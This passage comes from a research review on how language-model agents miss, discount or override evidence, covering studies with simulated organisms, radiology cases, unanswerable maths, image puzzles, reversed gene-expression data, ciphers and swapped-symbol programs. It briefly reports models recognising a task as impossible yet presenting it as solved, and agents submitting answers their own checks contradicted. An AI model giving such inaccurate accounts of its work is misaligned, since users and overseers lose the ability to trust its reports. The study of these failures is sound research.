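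These percentages come from a sample of the more than 25,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated the sample in two passes. It first labelled the messages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, commitments or final answers, and gave a supporting quotation for each label. It then added links between the labelled items, such as "informs" (from evidence to a judgement) or "contradicts" (from evidence to a hypothesis). The researchers searched the resulting graphs for fixed patterns, such as "evidence non-uptake", in which an item of evidence informs nothing later.

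In one such trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested all compounds with a certain formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one. It wrote that it was looking back at the list, but then simulated spectra for structures it chose itself.

The coding rules probably inflate the 68% figure. The annotating model was told to omit uncertain links. The rules also allow no direct link from evidence to the next test, so an agent that reads a list of files and then opens the right one can appear to have ignored the list. This may help explain why non-uptake was highest (82%) in domains where the agent mostly follows a procedure and lowest (60%) in those that require testing hypotheses.

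A single unused result also appears to be enough to mark a whole trace, which counts against agents that gather more of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best performer and made the most tool calls. It showed non-uptake in 81% of its traces but also revised a refuted hypothesis in 41%. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 35% and 13%. Non-uptake is clearly a poor way to rank models by how carefully they treat evidence. (These figures come from the paper's table of results by model. The accompanying text puts revision at only 4% for Claude, which is hard to square with the overall 26%.)

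Three experts checked 25 of the traces and agreed with the automatic coding 95.7% of the time. However, they appear to have marked existing labels and links as correct or incorrect, and non-uptake depends on links that are missing.

The main limitation, which better coding would not remove, is that a missing link looks the same whether the agent never registered the result, thought it irrelevant, failed to see what it implied, or used it without saying so. The 26% also lacks the right denominator, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) check which of 16 labelled reasoning failures predict a wrong diagnosis by agents that troubleshoot cloud systems. That makes the labels more useful, but a label that predicts errors may still describe a symptom rather than a cause.

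An audit can find where the evidence was lost if the agent writes out every step. In another trace from Ríos-García and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that its compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. One signal corresponded to six hydrogen atoms in the simulation but three in the measured spectrum. The agent noted the difference and concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It still submitted the isopropyl ester because simulations can contain errors, so the evidence was lost only at the last of the four stages.

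*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) suggests that such cases are common among failures. It assigns one main cause to each of 100 failed episodes by agents running on twelve models, and attributes 72 of them to mishandled evidence about what the task required. In 21 episodes, a check the agent had run printed the violation, but the agent did not fix it in any of its four submissions. The agent failed to run the decisive check in only five episodes.

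### A simulated organism with a known fault

To say which stage failed, a researcher needs to know the right answer and which observations point to it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) provides both by simulating 60 "organisms", each a network of 20 genes with three external signals and three measurable traits. Each organism has one hidden fault: a gene stuck at high or low activity, or a signal that never switches off. An agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it raises, lowers or blocks genes or switches on signals, and sees how the traits respond. It must name the fault before testing a remedy.

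The genes and signals have invented names, so an agent can't recall the answer from its training. This removes the strong prior that most of the altered puzzles rely on. Testing the effect of such a prior requires other experiments, including some that reverse familiar data.

Seven models each worked on all 60 organisms, for 420 sessions in total. They often cured an organism without understanding what was wrong with it. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 found a working remedy every time but scored 55% on diagnosis. This is possible because a change further down the network can compensate for a fault without removing it.

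Gogleva and colleagues first ruled out two simple explanations. Running more experiments didn't help. Within each model, sessions with more experiments than that model's median ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer. The available experiments were also enough to identify the cause in 53 of the 60 organisms. The researchers established this by simulating every possible fault under every permitted experiment, which also gave them a list of the rival faults that fit the initial symptoms and of the *discriminating* experiments, those whose results differ between a rival and the true fault.

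In 43 organisms, at least one rival fault also fits the initial symptoms, and an available experiment can distinguish it from the true fault. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. The evidence was rarely complicated, since in 97% of these sessions a distinguishing result came from changing a single gene or signal. It was also rarely late, since agents ran a median of 16 more experiments after first seeing such a result.

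Of the experiments agents chose, 24.1% were discriminating, compared with 19.2% for random choice. At the random rate, a dozen experiments would include at least one discriminating experiment about 92% of the time, so the 91% doesn't show that agents looked for such evidence. Agents with a discriminating result also may not have had enough evidence to exclude every rival, because a result can rule out one rival but not another. Of the 39 organisms in which experiments can exclude every rival, 15 require more than one experiment to do so.

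The paper's main example has a similar weakness. An agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to the value expected from the true fault, but after 14 more experiments the agent still blamed G008. However, according to the appendix, none of the single-target experiments before the diagnosis separated the two faults by the study's own threshold. The decisive result, a reading of 0.60 when a fault in G008 should have produced 0.79, came just after the agent had committed to G008.

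Agents that pushed the faulty component both up and down before answering were right in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% when they pushed it in only one direction. Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two effects may have made the evidence easier to interpret, or that the agents may have tested that component more thoroughly because they already suspected it.

#### The probes

To find where the evidence was lost, the researchers took one recorded session for each of the 43 organisms and cut it off just before the diagnosis. All but one of the recordings came from Opus 4.6. The researchers then asked all seven models a series of questions, giving less help each time.

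Probe 1 gives the model one observed reading, along with two possible faults and the reading each predicts. In an invented example, fault A predicts 0.80, fault B predicts 0.60, and the observed reading is 0.61. On 69 results that distinguish between the two faults, every model chose the right fault at least 97% of the time.

**Probe 2: a hypothesis to keep or revise.** The prompt is the same, except that it gives the model a working hypothesis. Six of the seven models revised the hypothesis every time the result contradicted it, and DeepSeek V3 did so 94% of the time. The last stage therefore works when the comparison is explicit. A model might revise less readily if it had proposed the hypothesis itself and pursued it through 20 experiments, but this probe doesn't test that.

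The models did much worse when a result was uninformative. On 43 items where the two predictions differed by less than the measurement noise, they correctly answered "undetermined" only 30% to 53% of the time under Probe 1. Otherwise, they usually picked the numerically closer prediction. This is a failure to judge relevance, but the models erred by using too much evidence rather than too little.

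**Probe 3** gives the model the full log, which has a median of 22 experiments. In version 3a, the prompt also lists the two candidate faults and the readings expected under each fault for every experiment. Version 3b lists the faults but not the expected readings, and version 3c lists neither. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with each model's result from its own live sessions for comparison.

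| Model | 3a: candidates and predictions | 3b: candidates only | 3c: neither | Live session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 65 | 58 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 70 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 74 | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91 | 56 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95 | 51 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88 | 53 | 77 | 26 |

Accuracy drops most between 3a and 3b, when the models have to work out for themselves what each fault would produce. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5 did no better than guessing between the two candidates, which would give about 50%. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the logs with ones recorded by Qwen 3.5. In both sets of logs, supplying the predictions raised accuracy by a median of 35 percentage points.

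This is good evidence that the models lose the evidence when they have to derive implications, but weaker evidence that they can pick out the decisive experiment unaided, which is how Gogleva and colleagues interpret the high scores on 3a. A model given predictions for every experiment can choose the candidate that fits better overall without deciding which experiment matters. Qwen 3.5's results are also hard to interpret, because it named the fault more often when given no candidates than it picked the right one of two.

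The derivation may be hard, because a model has to work out how the network behaves from the log, without knowing the equations, before it can predict a reading. A programmed baseline that knew the form of the equations and blocked and boosted every gene scored only 10% on diagnosis. The probe also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, so a reasoning model with a higher limit might do better. But on the car-wash question, the implication takes one short step, so inability is a less plausible explanation.

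The last two columns show that GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of these organisms in its own sessions but 37% from the borrowed logs, so its failures in its own sessions also came partly from the evidence it chose to collect. Opus 4.6 scored the same in both conditions, as expected, since nearly all the logs were its own.

### The same case under a narrow and an open instruction

Shin's radiology study tests a different point in the sequence. The life-threatening finding is in the text and its importance needs no calculation. Only the instruction changes. For model *m* and case *i*, the *inattentional gap* is

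IG(m, i) = R_open(m, i) − R_task(m, i)

where R is 1 if the reply reports the second finding and 0 if it doesn't, under the open instruction and the narrow task respectively. Shin averages the gap over cases with R_open = 1, which leaves out findings that the model can't report even when asked for everything.

Because of that restriction, the gap in each selected case is either 0 or 1 and never negative, so chance variation between runs can only increase the average. For example, a model that independently reported a finding in 70% of runs under each instruction would show an average gap of 0.3 instead of 0. This effect is negligible for the written cases, where open reporting was close to 100%, but it matters more for images.

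In 64 written cases, the models were asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. GPT-4o-mini reported the second finding in 9% of them, much like GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported it in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, none of the four models reported the second finding. The judging models read only the first 1,500 characters of each reply, which may have lowered the counts a little. In a later run with full replies, the two OpenAI models reported the second finding in about 20% of cases.

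A follow-up with 24 cases varied the number of questions about the nodule. Models always reported the second finding when there was no such question, but almost never when there was one, and their replies shrank to an average of 189 characters. Adding two more questions lengthened the replies to 1,046 characters, and Haiku then reported the finding in 88% of cases, though the OpenAI models still never did. If the narrow task had kept Haiku from detecting the finding, more questions about the nodule should not have led Haiku to report it again. Shin concludes that the breadth of the expected reply matters more than the load of the task.

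#### The star on the chest image

For images, Shin adapted the gorilla experiment by adding a small yellow star or a faint disc to the left or right lung area of 12 chest images, making 48 test images. Models were asked either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected. When counting, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned the star, while Haiku mentioned it in half of cases and Sonnet in 54%. When asked to describe everything, the four models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases.

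Open instructions can also produce false reports. On images with no added object, GPT-4o reported something artificial 36% of the time, so some of its correct reports may have been luck. Even so, all four models' reports tracked the presence of the object better than chance. The image set included two duplicated scenes and two pictures that weren't chest X-rays, but removing these didn't reverse any comparison.

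A model can more easily fail to register evidence in an image than in text. A written case contains the words "tension pneumothorax", but the model has to detect a star in an image from its pixels, and may do that less well when the task directs it to the ribs.

#### Is the model only following instructions?

One objection is that the model did what the user asked. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because they are following an instruction, to count passes. On this view, a task narrows attention through its instructions, so following instructions is not a rival explanation of the result.

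The reply defends the comparison with people, but it doesn't show where the evidence was lost. In the human experiment, researchers ask viewers afterwards whether they saw anything unusual. Shin's models got the open question in a separate run rather than after writing up the nodule. Asking a model in the same conversation whether it had seen anything else would be a closer match. If the model then names the collapsed lung, it had registered the finding but left it out of its write-up.

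The objection is stronger for some instructions than for others. When the user forbids any mention of other findings, a model that leaves them out is following the instruction, so the zero rate doesn't show whether it perceived them. A request for a detailed work-up of a nodule doesn't forbid mentioning other findings, and a competent radiologist would mention a collapsed lung. A model that omits it is at least showing bad judgement about what the user needs.

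Claude Opus 4.8's replies show that a model can register other evidence despite a narrow instruction. It reported the second finding in 83% to 96% of the narrowly instructed cases, in one reply calling it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". The rate was 96% even when the prompt said that mentioning other findings would count as a failure. GPT-5, a reasoning model, never reported the finding in its valid replies to the work-up request, but it often exhausted its output limit, which left only nine usable pairs of replies. The judges saw only the final replies, so GPT-5 may have mentioned the collapsed lung in its hidden chain of thought and then left it out of the reply.

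Shin also found that a second model, prompted to look for omissions, recovered every finding the first had left out. This confirms that the case description contained the information, but not that the first model had detected it.

The narrow-instruction result therefore fits best with a loss at the relevance stage, or between that stage and the written reply. Ruling out a loss at registration would require the same-conversation question or a reading of the model's activations.

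### Doubts raised early and then abandoned

When a reasoning model shows its full trace, a tester can see whether the evidence appeared there. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used questions that have no answer because a necessary fact is missing. Some are formulas such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", with no information about a or b. Others are school maths problems from which the researchers removed one number. The expected answer is a definite value, and the decisive evidence is that the question doesn't give enough information to calculate one.

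To find where a model first doubted the question, Fan and colleagues split each trace at its blank lines and had GPT-4o judge every step three times, taking the majority verdict. They then compared how often the traces contained such a doubt with how often the model identified the gap in its response and either declined to answer or asked for more information. The table gives percentages for the altered school problems.

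| Model | Doubt appears in the trace | First doubt, average step | Declines or asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 2.0 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-32B | 83.3 | 3.9 | 24.6 |
| S1.1-32B | 100 | 1.6 | 16.0 |

The gap was even wider on the formulas for QwQ-32B, which expressed doubt in every trace but never declined to answer. After identifying the problem, the models kept going. They reread the question, guessed what the user might have meant and started again. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,246 tokens on the altered school problems and 1,226 on the intact ones. GPT-4o, which has no long reasoning stage, used about 200 tokens on the altered problems and declined 46.9% of the time.

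In these traces, the model detected the evidence and identified it as relevant to whether the question could be answered, but didn't change its conclusion. A filter on the input therefore can't be the cause.

The doubts may mean less than the percentages suggest, because a model that questions everything would also doubt a sound problem. Habit can't fully explain them, though, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote "alternatively" about 17 times per response on the altered problems and fewer than twice on the intact ones. The scoring is also strict, because a model that points out the missing number, assumes a value and answers doesn't count as having declined to answer or asked for the number, though a user might find its answer helpful.

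Fan and colleagues suspect that training causes this. It rewards correct final answers to answerable questions and does too little to limit length, so a model may learn to keep searching rather than give up. Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the unanswerable formulas was enough to make it write longer responses and decline less often.

All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, but the behaviour persists. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that models can recognise that a design task has no solution and still present it as solved.

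### Separating description from reasoning in image puzzles

The clearest cases of evidence that a model never registered properly involve images. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. People find these puzzles easy, and many researchers have taken models' low scores as a sign of weak reasoning.

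Wang and colleagues divided the task into two stages. In the first, a model describes each image in words without seeing the others, so the description can't give away the rule. In the second, a model receives the descriptions together with the images and solves the puzzle. If performance improves, the original difficulty was at least partly in recognizing what the images show.

Scores improved on all three test sets. GPT-4o's rose from 8.1% to 20.1% on Mini-ARC, a set of small grid puzzles, and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, where the solver has to find what one group of drawings has in common and another lacks. The score of LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, rose from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE, where the solver has to work out which objects make a board light up.

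Changing the model that described the objects had a far larger effect. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA-1.5 still did the reasoning, the score on ACRE reached 82.5%, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o achieved alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently solve most of the puzzles once it had an accurate description of the objects.

The researchers also read the responses and assigned each error to the earliest step that went wrong. On a sample from Mini-ARC, 39 of 44 errors in the ordinary one-stage set-up began with misreading a grid. Counting only the earliest error hides later weaknesses, because a model that misreads the grid never gets a fair attempt at the reasoning. Adding descriptions cut misreadings from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so most of the puzzles no longer misread failed at the reasoning step instead. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o solved only one Mini-ARC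 puzzle in five.

Describing an image can do more than repair perception, because the describer was prompted to attend to objects, colours and shapes, which already settles part of what is relevant. Descriptions can also lose evidence. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) found that step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy on complex visual tasks. They attribute the drop to detail lost when a model turns an image into text.

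Kanade and Ganu also show that a correct answer doesn't prove the model registered the evidence. They paired 150 visual logic problems with simple questions about the same images, such as how many triangles a figure contains. Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to the logic problems, 29% of those with a correct final answer misdescribed something in the image. A tester who checks only the final answer would miss these errors.

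None of this directly supports the perception explanation for text. The grids in ARC-style puzzles show unfamiliar shapes and have no strong expected answer, so the misreadings seem to come from a limited ability to read images rather than from a prior that filters out unexpected details. Text also reaches the model as exact tokens, with nothing comparable to a blurred or miscounted square.

### Which stage each result implicates

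| Study | Stage most likely to have failed | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Undetermined in most traces | Silent use of the evidence |
| Gogleva and colleagues | Working out implications | Too little evidence in some sessions |
| Shin, written cases | Judging relevance | Deliberate omission from the reply |
| Shin, images | Registration or relevance | Deliberate omission from the reply |
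| Fan and colleagues | Changing the conclusion | A reasonable guess at the user's meaning |
| Wang and colleagues | Registration | Help with relevance from the descriptions |

Only the image experiments give positive evidence that models failed to register what they overlooked. In the text experiments, the models either handled the evidence correctly when asked about it, wrote it down themselves, or were never asked a question that would show whether they had registered it. Silent failures in text could therefore still be failures of perception, but the results of these studies can be explained without assuming so.

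The stage at which the evidence is lost also determines which repair is worth trying. Telling an agent to read the question carefully would do little if it can't predict what a faulty gene does, or if it has already written that the question can't be answered. Telling it what the faulty gene does would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

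## Testing whether prior expectations override the evidence

A model may keep the expected answer because its prior probability was too high for the contrary evidence to outweigh. This isn't necessarily a defect, since any good reasoner with a strong prior will sometimes do the same. A test therefore has to distinguish a model that correctly discounts weak evidence from one that nearly ignores clear evidence.

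### How much evidence it takes to overturn a prior

Bayes' rule gives the standard for weighing a prior against evidence. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here the odds compare the familiar reading of a question with the altered one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the familiar reading is right, divided by its probability if the altered reading is right.

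Suppose a user types a famous puzzle with one word changed. Before considering that word, the model assigns odds of 99 to 1 that the user wants the familiar puzzle. The changed word is 50 times more likely if the user meant the altered puzzle, so the likelihood ratio is 1/50. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 99/50, or about 2 to 1, which means the familiar puzzle still has a probability of about 66%. A model that weighs the evidence correctly will therefore solve the familiar puzzle in every run if it always acts on the more likely reading, and in about two runs out of three if it samples readings in proportion to their probability.

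The result depends on how easily someone who wanted the familiar puzzle could have typed the altered wording by mistake. "Now" for "not" is an easy slip, so the altered word is plausibly only 50 times likelier, or even less, to come from someone who means it. Hardly anyone types "permanently infertile" by accident when asking about Fibonacci's rabbits. If that phrase is 10,000 times likelier from someone who means it, the probability of the familiar reading drops to about 1%. Two independent clues, each 50 times likelier under the altered reading, together bring it below 4%.

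A model that uses the familiar reading because it reasonably suspects a typing error should give up that reading once the user spells out or confirms the change, whereas a model that fails to heed clear statements will keep it. On the altered Chinese puzzles, assuring models that the wording was correct removed only a small part of the failures, so most of the failures don't look like sensible correction.

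Noisy-channel accounts of reading, from psycholinguistics, apply the same rule to people. The reader treats the words on the page as a possibly corrupted copy of what the writer intended, and infers a plausible sentence that could easily have been corrupted into those words. Someone who reads "The nurse gave the thermometer the patient" will probably assume the writer left out "to". On this account, readers should correct an implausible sentence more readily when the correction is small, and less readily when they trust the writer to be careful.

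Neither account explains why the chain of thought doesn't mention the contradicting evidence. A model that treats a word as a probable mistake could include a sentence to that effect in its chain of thought.

### Two ways a prior could win

In the perception explanation, the prior filters the evidence at the input. The prior could also compete with the evidence later, so that the model takes in the evidence but the expected answer still has more support when the model writes its conclusion. These two versions predict different results on most tests.

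| Test | Filter at the input | Competition at the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about the evidence | It can't report the evidence | It reports the evidence correctly |
| Read the chain of thought | The evidence is missing, or a familiar version replaces it | The evidence may appear and then lose |
| Read the internal activations | They don't contain the evidence | They contain the evidence |
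| Weaken the prior and leave the evidence alone | Uptake rises | Uptake rises |

Many experiments use only the last of these tests. It can show that a prior matters, but not where it acts.

### Reversing the evidence in biological data

The most thorough test of this kind uses data analysis instead of puzzles. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave AI agents multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells. The agents wrote and ran code to analyse the data files. Zhang and Li kept 18 of the 193 questions in an existing benchmark. A single statistic could decide each of the 18, and the original data supported its official answer.

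One question asks which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker. The deciding statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. Zhang and Li prepared the data in several versions:

- **Intact:** the original file, plus a copy with the cells and genes in a different order, which leaves the evidence unchanged.
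- **Withdrawn:** a file without PECAM1.
- **Reversed:** a file in which PECAM1 and another of the four genes, PAX7, have exchanged values in every cell, so that the data now support PAX7.

They recomputed the statistic on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also rewrote all the files in one standard format, because during development an agent had discovered a swap from an old file name in the metadata. Each run started in a fresh workspace without web access.

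Their main measure, *evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA), combines an agent's answers across the versions:

EGA = P[ a(intact) = c **and** (a(withdrawn) ≠ a(intact) **or** flag(withdrawn)) **and** a(reversed) = c′ ]

Here a is the agent's answer, c is the original correct answer and c′ is the answer that the reversed data support. The flag is an explicit statement that the data don't support an answer. An agent gets credit only if it answers correctly with the original data, reacts when the evidence is removed, and switches to c′ when the data are reversed.

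On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs gave the right answer from the intact data. Eleven still answered PECAM1 after the swap, and only three runs, all by Claude Haiku 4.5, met every condition. Across the 18 questions, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 were 95% accurate, but their evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) was 41%. They answered 83% of the questions correctly without seeing any data. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 100% on accuracy and 33% on EGA. Reordering the cells and genes changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so chance variation doesn't explain the gap between accuracy and EGA.

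The drop from 95% to 41% overstates how often a prior expectation overrode contrary evidence, because withdrawing data removes evidence for an answer without adding evidence against it. An agent that has to choose one of four genes can reasonably choose the missing one if it knows that the other three mark different cells. Opus 5.5 did this on the PECAM1 question, noting that the gene was absent and calling it "the only option left". When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn data and in none with intact data.

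The ranking of agents has a similar problem. Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate, at 87%, but had the highest EGA, at 56%. This was partly because, when data was withdrawn, it changed its answer without reporting that anything was missing. If agents get credit only when they explicitly report the missing data, every agent's EGA falls to between 17% and 28%.

The reversed files are the better test of whether a prior overrides evidence. The Claude agents followed the reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%.

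Keeping the old answer is sometimes defensible. One reversed file listed the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the retina's rod cells, under cone cells. Sonnet 5 found the gene most active in cones, decided that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods". Bayes' rule can support that choice, because a labelling error is far more probable than a mistake in such well-established biology.

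Zhang and Li give two reasons why justified suspicion can't be the general explanation. In most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Agents were also only slightly more likely to follow reversals that would look ordinary to a biologist, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, which they followed in 67% of runs.

Prior knowledge alone doesn't explain some of the results, however. Agents followed the reversed data in 62% of runs where they had answered correctly without data, and in 57% of the others. If prior knowledge were the whole explanation, the first figure should be lower than the second. On one question, the Claude models never guessed the original answer without data, yet they never followed the reversal either, possibly because that question allows a second reasonable analysis.

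### Hiding the gene names

Questions differ in many ways besides how well models know the answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the prior. In their key experiment, Zhang and Li changed the prior on the same questions. They took ten questions that name genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, such as G21386, in the data, question, answer options and background text. The measurements stayed the same, and the deciding statistic still supported the same options. The table shows percentages for the three Claude agents combined.

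| Measure | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87 | 27 |
| Correct on intact data | 94 | 91 |
| Follows reversed data | 58 | 93 |
| Credit for the old answer on reversed data | 36 | 4 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |

Hiding the names reduced the accuracy of the models' guesses almost to chance, which is 25% for four options, but hardly affected their analysis of intact data, so the agents could evidently find the answer in the numbers. Once they no longer recognised the genes, they nearly always followed the reversed evidence too. Sonnet 5 rose from 43% to 97%, and the two GPT-5.6 agents rose from 53% to 93% and 87%.

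Zhang and Li caution that removing the gene names also removes other meaningful cues, so competition from prior knowledge is an important explanation for the result but not necessarily the only one. The names also give an agent a reason to suspect an error. A careful scientist who sees a blood-vessel gene active in the wrong cells may doubt the file, but would have no reason to doubt it if the gene were called G21386. The jump from 58% to 93% therefore shows that recognising the genes caused most of the failures to follow reversed data, but it doesn't show how many of those failures were unreasonable.

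Results improved less when data was withdrawn. Credit for the old answer fell only from 79% to 52%, because agents could still check the three remaining genes, find that none fitted and choose the fourth.

On four synthetic genetics problems, where memorised biology is little use, the Claude agents' answers changed to match the reversed data 53% of the time. Two runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so the agents responded to the reversal about as much as their inconsistency between runs allowed. Their accuracy was low because their estimates were imprecise.

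### Why one transcript can't settle the question

Zhang and Li also prove that a single run can't establish whether an answer depended on the data. For any transcript in which an agent analyses the original file and answers correctly, we can define two agents that would both produce exactly that transcript from that file. Given the reversed file, the first would switch its answer and the second would keep it. An evaluator who sees only the original run must therefore give both agents the same verdict, although only the first follows the evidence.

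The proof rules out certainty, but a transcript can still be informative, for example when an agent writes that it chose an answer by elimination.

Evaluators can misuse even the information they have. Zhang and Li had Opus 5.5 grade condensed transcripts against the original answer key, without telling it that the data might have changed. It preferred runs that followed the reversed data to runs that ignored them in only about 12% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The key was wrong for those files, so Opus 5.5 mostly rewarded agents for matching the incorrect key.

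### Ciphers: the right letters and the wrong word

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places away in the alphabet. A model that decodes a message letter by letter writes the evidence, the decoded letters, in its chain of thought. It then only has to copy them into the answer.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that GPT-4 often failed at this last step. For example, it could decode S, T, A, Z and then answer "STAY". They tested seven-letter strings ranging from common words, such as "shrines", to nonsense, such as "xcbrouw", and encoded each string with every possible shift. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 70% on the common words to 26% on the nonsense. The table compares these two extremes for two shifts, with 100 strings per row.

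| Correct answer | Letters all right, final answer wrong | Some letter wrong, final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, shift of 4 | 7 of 26 | 34 of 74 |
| Nonsense, shift of 4 | 14 of 21 | 1 of 79 |
| Common word, shift of 13 | 1 of 16 | 55 of 84 |
| Nonsense, shift of 13 | 9 of 16 | 19 of 84 |

When the letters in GPT-4's chain of thought correctly spelled nonsense, the model changed them more than half the time. In these cases, it mentioned the evidence but did not use it. A filter on the input can't explain this, because the letters were already in the chain of thought.

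The same tendency helped GPT-4 get many common words right. It decoded every letter correctly for only 16% to 26% of the strings, so its letters were unreliable evidence, and Bayes' rule would also have favoured a real word. Correcting towards a real word causes an error when the message really is nonsense. A shift of 13 is common in online forums, and Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had partly memorised it, which gave the model another way to reach the answer when its letters were wrong.

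Training for reasoning reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 on the same kind of cipher. The model's accuracy was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable, and it tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so McCoy and colleagues could not check whether the model decoded the letters correctly before giving a wrong answer.

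Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. In one example, the model correctly decoded the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l but then answered "infield". The correct word, "infidel", begins with the token "inf", but the model produced the more likely token "in", followed by "field". The model also favoured common words when it formed acronyms. When asked to count repeated letters, it was accurate for round numbers but scored zero for most other lengths.

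Zhang and colleagues looked for the prior using the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into scores for possible answers. They compared these scores with the guesses the model made before seeing the encoded word. Most layers matched the guesses on nearly every question or on almost none. This shows that the prior is visible in particular layers, but a correlation can't show that those layers suppress the correct answer. Two attempts to weaken the prior by adjusting a single direction in the activations brought no significant improvement, so a single direction doesn't seem to control the prior.

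Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 11.5% to 49.2% on counting and from 12.8% to 46.3% on acronyms, but only from 31.9% to 34.5% on ciphers. The instruction contains no information about the answer, so inability can't explain all of the earlier failures.

Retraining a single layer raised cipher accuracy to 99.4%, even though no test answer had appeared in the training examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the necessary information, but thousands of training examples could also have taught it the procedure. A direct test supported neither explanation. *Probes*, small networks trained to read the answer from the activations, scored close to zero on answers they had not seen in training. For ciphers, the letters the model writes out are better evidence that it had the answer available.

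### Programs in which plus means minus

Cipher tests don't show whether models struggle with improbable answers or with unfamiliar tasks in general. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these two possibilities. They gave models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules defining what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables.

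In one condition, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". In another, symbols from a rare ancient script replaced the familiar ones. Both conditions require the model to consult the rules, but only the swapped symbols conflict with what it has learned. The table shows percentage accuracy on 162 programs adapted by hand from coding problems.

| Model | Usual symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
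|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B with chain of thought | 69 | 33 | 3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |

Most of these models were much less accurate with misleading symbols than with meaningless ones, as we would expect if prior expectations compete with the evidence. Chain-of-thought prompting didn't help when the symbols were swapped. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the usual symbols from 25% to 77%, but accuracy on the swapped ones went from 5% to 2%.

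The two conditions aren't perfectly matched. A program in the rare script produces the same result as the ordinary program, so a model could infer the usual meanings from the program's structure and still answer correctly. That strategy fails when the symbols are swapped.

The way the rules were written also mattered. QwQ-32B's 7% score came from rules that describe each small step of a calculation. When the same rules were written in a coarser notation, the model scored 71% on the swapped programs. Its expectations about "+" were presumably the same both times, so the strength of the prior can't explain the difference by itself. For the model to follow the supplied rules over its prior, the rules have to be easy enough to apply.

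Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a capable model can set aside a very familiar meaning, at least in simple programs. On long, deeply nested, computer-generated programs, it scored 69% with the usual symbols, 47% with unfamiliar ones and 39% with swapped ones. Most of that loss came from having to rely on the rules, since 22 of the 30 points were already lost with unfamiliar symbols, which had no usual meaning to set aside.

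### Sentences that describe unlikely events

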